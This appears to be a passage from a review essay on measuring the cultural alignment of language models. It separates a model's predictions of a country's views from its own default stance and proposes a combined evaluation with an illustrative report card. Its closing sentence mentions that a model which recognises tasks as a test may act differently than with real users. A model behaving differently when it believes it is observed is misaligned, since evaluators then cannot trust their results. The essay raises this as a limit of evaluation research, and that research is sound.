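Most of the tests above give the model information about the user or limit its answer to two options. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models only a question, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in one of 12 languages. The right answer depends on the country, and the 44 questions have separate answers for 49 places. In the 11 languages other than English, the models' replies included the American answer 50% of the time. That answer would have been correct by coincidence for 26% of the combinations of question and place.

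Most of the excess came from replies that gave the correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. These were 17.5% of all replies. In another 6.5%, the American fact replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the American date of 1787. The comparison of 50% with 26% somewhat overstates the preference, because a reply that lists several countries has more chances to include the American answer than a reply that names one.

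The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the American answers more frequent. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that the trained versions listed more answers per question, usually adding the United States as the extra example. The increases in total answers and in American answers had a correlation of 0.95. A habit of being thorough could explain much of the pattern, without any preference for American ways. This study also tested facts and not values.

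### When the subject is a social norm

Social norms are closer to values than phone numbers are, but a model that fails to adapt to them may simply lack knowledge of them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ. For many scenarios they could barely predict which societies approved more of the behaviour, though they did better on some, especially kissing and flirting. If a model gives Sudanese and Canadian users the same advice about manners, it may lack knowledge of how the norms differ, or it may be able to describe the difference but not use it. Only asking the model directly about the norm can show which explanation is right.

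*The Culture Within* (2026) asked models for advice with and without naming a country, and with and without stating the relevant norm. When asked who should represent a company in Sudan, Llama listed language skills and industry expertise. When the prompt added that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected figure. Llama may not have known the norm, or may not have treated it as relevant until the prompt stated it.

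The prompts that named no country better show the difference between describing a view and holding it. When these prompts stated a true norm that conflicted with a model's usual advice, the model often kept to that advice. Llama, for example, still recommended keeping an arm's length away when told that people stand close together. All three models dismissed norms about gender roles as outdated stereotypes. When the same prompts also named the country, the models accepted the norms they had rejected.

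The models may have a default position on gender roles that they set aside, without changing it, when advising someone about a particular country. At least some of the cases could have a simpler explanation. When no country is named, "people stand close together" sounds like a claim about people in general, which is false, so a model can reject it without having an opinion about personal space. It is harder to explain the dismissal of gender norms as "outdated" this way, because the word expresses disapproval.

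Models can also apply a norm more strictly than the people who live with it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) separates recognising a norm from choosing to follow it, and compares models with human participants. The models treated public courtesy as binding where people let each other do what was comfortable, and they followed customs about symbolic gifts more than people did. The predictions about Russians and premarital sex were exaggerated in the same way, but here the exaggeration affects what the model recommends. Adapting a model better to a country's norms could therefore make its advice worse for the many people there who treat those norms as optional.

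Supplying a norm in the prompt can change a model's reply without changing the model. In an example from *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a model gives advice on sunscreen, and with explicit guidance on local norms it adds advice on suitable clothing. The researchers had frozen the model's weights, so its answers to everyone else stayed the same.

### Training a model on national survey results

Training does change the weights, so it could in principle change the default stance too. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models on Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Each example consisted of a country, a question, its options and the share of respondents who had chosen each one. The prompt asked how someone from, say, Andorra would answer. The training then adjusted the model's token-probability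 distribution towards the population distribution by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Loss = Σ *H*(*i*) log [*H*(*i*) / *P*(*i*)]

*H*(*i*) is the share of the country's respondents who chose option *i*, and *P*(*i*) is the probability the model gives to that option's letter. Suppose a country splits 62 to 38. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.28, and one that predicts 60 to 40 has a loss below 0.001. Training on this loss, unlike training on the most common answer, rewards a model for matching the split among respondents.

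The training data covered 46 countries and 150 of the first 163 questions. The researchers held out eight African countries, a group of 11 countries with medium GDP, and questions 199 to 259. They used the 35 questions on religious and ethical values for validation, so the published test scores leave out the subject many people would most want to see scores for.

The table shows results for two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which (Instruct) was trained to act as an assistant. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with another country chosen at random but still compared the answer with the original country's survey results.

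| Model and test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Instruct, African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Instruct, average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| Base, African countries, familiar questions | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.823 |
| Base, African countries, new questions | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.751 |
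| Base, average of all five tests | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.787 |

Training helped most with new countries on familiar questions, where the model had already learned how people in 46 other countries answered. On new questions in the African countries, the base model gained only 0.014. The Instruct model gained far more, but it started from a much lower score. Assistant training tends to concentrate token probabilities on one option, so much of the Instruct model's gain may come from learning to spread them out again.

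The last column supports the same conclusion, since about three quarters of the improvement, averaged over the seven models, remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Cao and colleagues write that accuracy dropped by 16.7% on average in this test and take this as evidence that the trained models respond to the country named, but their own table implies a drop of only about 3%. The test somewhat understates how much the models respond to the country, because countries resemble one another. Still, the models seem to have learned mostly how people's answers are distributed across survey options in general. Their predictions also varied less from country to country than the real results do.

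The trained models also did better on Pew's Global Attitudes survey, which was not part of the training. Llama 3 Instruct's score on ten varied countries rose from 0.617 to 0.767, and its top option matched the public's on 56% of questions, up from 47%. Published results from either survey may have been in the original models' training data, but that can't easily explain why scores improved only after the new training.

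None of these results shows that the model's default stance, or its conduct in other tasks, moved towards any of the countries. Every training prompt named a country, so the loss did not measure the model's answers when no country is named. A model could lower the loss by improving its predictions for Egypt and Sweden without changing its default answers. Those answers could also shift as a side effect, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, but the loss does not specify a direction, and with 46 countries in the training data there is no single public for them to move towards.

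The researchers did not measure the default after training. They describe their models as suitable only for predicting survey answers, and say further work would be needed to claim that the models are less biased or better aligned in general use. Their training method, low-rank adaptation, stores the changes in a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights untouched. A developer could switch the additional weights on for polling and off for conversation, which would leave the default unchanged.

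### What survey training changes elsewhere

A small experiment comes closer to testing a model's default stance directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on American answers from OpinionQA. The prompts contained only the question and its options, with no instruction to imagine an American. The training therefore targeted the model's answers to plain questions, which most researchers use to measure a default stance.

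After training, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the American public was 0.13 on new questions, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Temperature scaling alone had already reduced the distance to 0.17, so about half of the gain required no new information about Americans. Training on one subject usually helped with others. For example, training on questions about politics improved the model's match on trust in institutions.

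Jo then asked the model eight open questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and generated 100 replies to each before and after training. The replies showed no discernible difference, although the model's opinions had moved towards those of Americans on the usual multiple-choice measure. If this result holds up, even a change in a model's answers to plain survey questions is weak evidence that its conduct has changed.

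The evidence for "no change" is weak, since one person compared the replies by reading them and did not report a scoring scheme. That person could easily have missed a modest shift in how often the model favoured one side. The model is also far smaller than anything people use as a general assistant. But Jo's explanation is plausible for larger models too. The training rewarded only the choice of a letter, so it was unlikely to affect the paragraphs the model writes.

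The training did make the model worse at another multiple-choice task, MMLU, which tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. The model gave fewer correct answers in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. It also spread its probability more evenly over the options, which helps when the public is divided but hurts when one answer is right. Jo suspects that training on answer letters disrupted the model's use of letters in general, which would explain why its written replies were unaffected.

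A comparison with a different dataset supports this. Jo trained the same model on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people are asked to name, for example, something people read besides books. The model's MMLU results improved, but its writing got worse. It stopped partway through about one in three stories and regularly left out the punchlines of jokes, apparently because it had learned to stop after a few words. In both cases, the side effects were more closely related to the format of the training answers than to their subject.

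*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) tested adaptation to cultural values more directly and found that training on World Values Survey data alone worked poorly. The models adapted to different cultures remained hard to tell apart, did worse on other tasks and lost some factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of norms in specific situations made the cultures more distinct. The paper also mentions an earlier finding that training on survey answers from other continents generally brought models closer to people in Oceania. Similarly, much of the improvement in Cao's experiment remained even with the wrong country name. In both cases, part of the improvement came from matching survey respondents in general rather than those of a particular country.

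*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that survey training can change how a model acts, though it did not study countries. The researchers raised or lowered a model's ratings of chosen values in survey-style training data and kept its other ratings close to what they had been. The changes carried over to the model's answers to new survey questions, its judgements on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and its choices in a text-based decision task. How far they carried over depended strongly on the model, the value, and how the training data described the value.

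This training changed the ratings the model itself gave, whereas Cao's models learned what other people would say. It is reasonable to expect more transfer when training targets the model's own answers, but Jo's unchanged paragraphs show that transfer isn't guaranteed. None of the studies described here trained a model to predict a country's opinions and then compared its default stance and advice with those from before training. Default answers already vary with wording, so such a comparison would also have to show a change larger than that variation. Without this evidence, a developer who trains a model on Egyptian survey results can claim that it predicts Egyptian opinion better, but can't say whether it will give the recruiter in Cairo a different shortlist.

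## How to measure description and stance separately

Separating a model's predictions from its stance takes extra work, and some researchers would question whether it is worth doing. They define alignment with a country as matching the distribution of its people's views, so for them a close match is the goal.

### The case for treating a match as alignment

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that AI systems should reflect the variety of human values, whereas standard training fits them to one averaged preference. They describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

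- An *Overton pluralistic* model answers a contested question by setting out every reasonable position. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects whatever value, school of thought or group the prompt specifies.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of that population says "yes", the model says "yes" in 70% of its replies.

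Under the distributional form, a model succeeds when it matches a population. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise define cultural alignment as reproducing the distribution of a population's values. They point out that some Danes oppose abortion, as some Americans do, but that the issue is much less contentious in Denmark. The two cultures therefore differ partly in their pattern of disagreement. Yao and colleagues extend the definition to conduct, requiring a model's responses and behaviour in culturally sensitive situations to match the distribution of a community's judgments.

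A reasonable argument for these definitions is that a model always has some default, and if nobody chooses it, it will depend on whatever texts and raters the developer happened to use. Matching the people who use the model is at least a target that a developer can defend in public.

Sorensen and colleagues also report that training models as assistants moves their answers further from the public's. For Google's Gemma 7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States. Much of the increase may only reflect the model putting more of its probability on fewer answers, so the figures don't show that it came to favour different views.

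The distributional definition doesn't specify whether the prompt names the country, so it covers both an accurate prediction of a country's views and a default stance that matches them. How to classify cultural alignment is also unsettled. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists cultural alignment under steerable pluralism, but it lists GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers use to measure cultural alignment, under distributional alignment.

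Sorensen and colleagues suggest mostly descriptive uses for distributional pluralism, such as simulating populations and piloting surveys. They add that its randomness is unwelcome where a developer must control behaviour tightly, and that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three forms of pluralism at once. Their paper therefore supports matching as a general goal less strongly than its title suggests.

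### Is there a stance to separate?

A more radical objection is that models have no stance of their own. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) argues that a model is a "superposition of perspectives" rather than an individual with values, and that each prompt brings out one of those perspectives.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point with the game of 20 questions. A model doesn't pick an object at the start, as a human player would. It only has to keep its answers consistent with some object, so there is no fact about which object it had in mind. If values work the same way, a country prediction and a default stance are just outputs under two different conditions.

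In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made five models choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes", either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The researchers compared the contexts two at a time for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Relative to its own average, every model leaned towards richer "Global North" countries when the question had no context, and towards "Global South" countries in the vlog script. The question without context is therefore one context among several, and apparently not a typical one.

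In the same study, however, the models' broad ranking of 50 possible outcomes stayed largely the same across contexts, while the finer trade-offs shifted. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the default stance belongs to the Assistant, which would explain such stability. Anthropic has also reported a link between assistant-like behaviour and a pattern of activity inside several open models, though it acknowledges that these models' personas can be unstable.

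Measuring description and stance separately doesn't depend on which account is right. Even a model that only plays roles gives some answer when nobody assigns it one, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that users are unlikely to mention their nationality.

The default can matter a great deal to such users. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that American-made models assumed the American institutional framework in 43% of responses to English prompts but in under 1% of responses to Chinese ones. Chinese-made models assumed the Chinese framework in 3% of responses to English prompts and 51% of responses to Chinese ones. Someone in Lagos who asks in English about a tenancy dispute may therefore get advice based on American law, which doesn't help them even if the model would assume a different framework in another language.

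The functional argument affects how to measure a default. A survey question alone is not enough, because the same value may be expressed differently in an essay or a hiring task.

### Why a match is not enough

A model, like a person, can predict a view and still reject it. The difference also appears in what models write, so it can be observed even if, as supporters of the functional argument may reply, a model has no private conviction behind its forecast. In *The Culture Within*, three models had to pick the behaviour documented for a named country from a list of options, and also gave advice freely. Where they had picked correctly, their advice matched the documented behaviour in only 65%, 69% and 81% of cases.

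Majority support also doesn't make an answer right. One World Values Survey item asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. If 10% of a country thinks so, a distributionally pluralistic model would agree in one conversation in ten. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest allowing only reasonable answers. But someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the filtered answers no longer match the population's.

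*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises three further difficulties. It is unclear which population should count, unequal social structures help produce the distribution of opinion, and opinion changes over time. A developer can reduce the last problem by updating the target with new survey data, but this won't settle the other two.

Closely matching a divided public also conflicts with holding a view. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of GlobalOpinionQA's question-country pairs, no answer gets more than 60% of responses. On these pairs, a model that always gives the same answer is at least 0.40 from the population in total variation distance. It can get closer only by varying its answer between conversations.

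A model could give different answers in stable proportions, but each user would still get only one of them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the general point that the distribution of outputs across prompts "is not what any given user experiences". Two people in the same country who ask for the same advice could get opposite recommendations by chance. An Overton reply avoids this by giving both people the range of views, though not in proportion to how common each view is.

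Supporters of matching can fairly reply that a model will resemble some publics more than others whatever its developer does. This is a strong reason to report how far the model's default stance is from each country's views, but it doesn't show that the distance should be zero.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works and recommend keeping "descriptive fidelity" separate from the choice of how a system should act. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether close alignment is desirable under any of their prompts. Measuring description and stance separately is useful whether or not it is, since even someone who wants a model's own answers to match a public's views has to measure the answers it gives by default.

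### A combined evaluation

The design proposed below combines parts that researchers have published separately. No study appears to have used the whole design.

1. **Choose the items.** Take about 100 survey questions, some of them from a survey fielded after the model's knowledge cutoff. Include questions on which countries barely differ. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model which invents differences on such questions is amplifying stereotypes.
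2. **Write a practical task for each item.** For the statement about men and business executives, the task could be to choose between two equally qualified applicants for a chief executive's post.
3. **Use three prompts.** Ask the plain question, ask how people in a named country would answer, and set the task. Run the task both with and without the user's country in the background. The third-person prompt shouldn't mention "your view".
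4. **Use two readouts.** For the prediction, collect stated percentages and repeated single answers. For the default, collect single answers from fresh conversations and free replies that a person or a second model classifies. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's readouts agree on the top answer alongside its alignment score.
5. **Record replies that take no side.** Count refusals separately from replies that set out several positions, since the latter may be good Overton answers.
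6. **Vary the form.** Reword and negate the statements, reverse the options, and repeat the plain question in a few ordinary settings, such as drafting an essay.
7. **Add baselines.** Calculate the error of a uniform answer, of the world average and of a lookup table. The table would give the country's last published figure, or the average for neighbouring countries if there is none. Using it as a country-level baseline is also a proposal made here, adapted from the table that Chen and colleagues built for individual respondents.

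One weakness of the practical task is that people's survey answers don't determine how they act either. Yao and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles only weakly recover the priorities people set in concrete situations. A model that answers one way and acts another may therefore be no less consistent than a person. Ideally, people from the country would do the same tasks, so that researchers could compare them with the model.

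The results go into four separate measures. Let *H* be the population distribution for an item, *P* the country prediction, *S* the distribution of the model's plain answers over all wordings and runs, and *d* total variation:

prediction error = average of *d*(*P*, *H*) over the items

default distance = average of *d*(*S*, *H*) over the items

stability = average share of runs that give the item's most common answer

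transfer = share of task choices that favour the same side as that answer

Before calculating stability, a researcher has to reverse the answers to negated statements. With two options, stability can't fall below 50%, and a model that chose at random in the tasks would score about 50% on transfer.

### An invented report card

Suppose a survey asks four yes-or-no questions in one country after the knowledge cutoffs of two models, C and D. A real evaluation would need far more questions, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The table gives the percentage saying "yes".

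| Source of the figure | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Model C, prediction | 76 | 74 | 57 | 35 |
| Model C, default | 10 | 15 | 20 | 85 |
| Model D, prediction | 50 | 95 | 90 | 65 |
| Model D, default | 86 | 62 | 65 | 25 |
| World average | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Previous survey in the country | 77 | 72 | 64 | 42 |

C's predictions miss by 4, 4, 3 and 5 points, so its average prediction error is 4.0. Its default answers are 70, 55, 40 and 55 points from the population, an average of 55.0. D's average prediction error is 30.0, and its default answers are an average of 6.0 points from the population. The last three rows of the report card are assumed, because they can't be calculated from the table above.

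| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in points | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Default distance, in points | 55.0 | 6.0 |
| Stability | 85% | 72% |
| Transfer, no country in the task | 80% | 55% |
| Transfer, country in the task | 65% | 56% |
| Plain questions with a usable answer | 96% | 71% |

C describes this public well but usually takes the opposite side. It acts on its own answers in four out of five tasks. When the task mentions the user's country, 35% of its choices favour the local majority's side, compared with 20% when it doesn't.

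D's default is close to local opinion, but this doesn't show that D knows the country. Its predictions are worse than a uniform answer, which would miss by 20.0 points on average. The small default distance also depends on D answering inconsistently. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a distance of 30.0, and one that matched the population perfectly would have a stability of 70%, about the same as D's.

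D's survey answers are weak evidence of its conduct, since its transfer is barely above chance. They also leave out the 29% of replies to plain questions in which D took no side. If that share is the same for item 1, D's full "yes" share could be from 61% to 90%, compared with 80% in the population.

C's success looks more modest when compared with the baselines. Repeating the previous survey would give an error of 5.25 points, only slightly worse than C's 4.0. On the first three items, the old figures are better, with an average error of 3.0 points to C's 3.7. C's whole advantage comes from item 4, where opinion moved by 12 points and C's prediction captured most of the change. A result like this across more items would be good evidence that C does more than reproduce old surveys.

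### Which result each user needs

A survey researcher who wants to estimate a public's opinion needs the prediction error on items from after the cutoff, compared with the baselines. C would be the obvious choice. Its default answers are far from the public's, but that wouldn't matter as long as they didn't affect its predictions. The researcher can check this by testing whether C's errors lean towards its own answers. To study groups within the country, the researcher would also need the error for each group.

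A developer adapting a product to the country needs the transfer figures most, ideally measured on tasks similar to the product's. The prediction error shows whether a model has local knowledge, and the two transfer figures show whether mentioning the country changes the model's behavior. If C's knowledge is good but rarely affects its advice, adding the user's country to the product's standing instructions may help, but D would first need better information about the country.

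The developer can't tell from either figure whether a change is an improvement. Recommending a respectful form of address that local people expect is probably harmless, but ranking male applicants higher because most people in the country prefer male executives is discrimination, and it may be illegal there too. The developer has to decide which local views should affect the product before trying to raise either figure.

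An auditor checking whose values a model favours should start by calculating the default distance for many countries. D's distance of 6.0 points from one public means little if D is 7 points from a dozen others. The auditor also needs the stability figure, since a ranking of countries is meaningless if rewording the questions changes it. The auditor should report prediction error in a different part of the audit.

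An audit that uses only multiple-choice questions, without a practical task such as giving advice, could miss most of the difference in how well a model's advice fits different countries. In *The Culture Within*, when the prompts gave no evidence about local norms, the three models' free-form advice fitted five English-speaking countries better than 70 others by 22 to 26 points. When the models chose from listed options, the gap ranged from 11 points in the same direction to about one point in the opposite direction.

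### Costs and remaining limits

The model runs are affordable for a research group. Suppose there are 100 items, ten countries and one language. Asking each item as a plain question in five wordings and two option orders, with ten repeats, takes 10,000 runs. Collecting five stated distributions and 20 single-answer predictions for each item and country takes another 25,000. Running each of 100 tasks ten times without a country and ten times with each country adds 11,000. The total is 46,000 runs per model. Repeating 100 items ten times in another setting would add 1,000.

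Wedgwood and colleagues used about 5,250 runs per model, while Trhlik and colleagues used 126,000 for the country comparisons alone. A narrow audit can be much smaller. Jeripity Venkata made 840 calls in total and recorded the exact model versions so that others could repeat them.

The human work is harder to reduce. Translators have to check the wordings, and someone has to write 100 tasks that involve the intended value and little else. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 participants to cover just four communities. Post-cutoff items depend on new surveys, and a model with a later cutoff may need newer ones. A small team could drop the human task results and the second language first, and limit its claims accordingly.

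Even the full design can't establish why a model gives an answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one domain, models had similar output accuracy even though their decision processes differed greatly in how well they fitted an organisation's values. The reason for choosing the male applicant is as hard to identify as it was with Khan and colleagues' cover letters. Changing the applications could rule out an unintended difference between them as the explanation, but favouring men and expecting the company to favour them can lead to the same choice every time.

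The choice of tasks also affects the transfer figure. A model may act on its view of gender roles when choosing an executive but ignore it when helping a couple divide the housework, so an average over both tasks would not describe either case accurately. Adding more tasks cannot fully solve this, because no list covers everything users ask for. If a model recognises the tasks as a test, it may also choose differently than it would for an actual recruiter.
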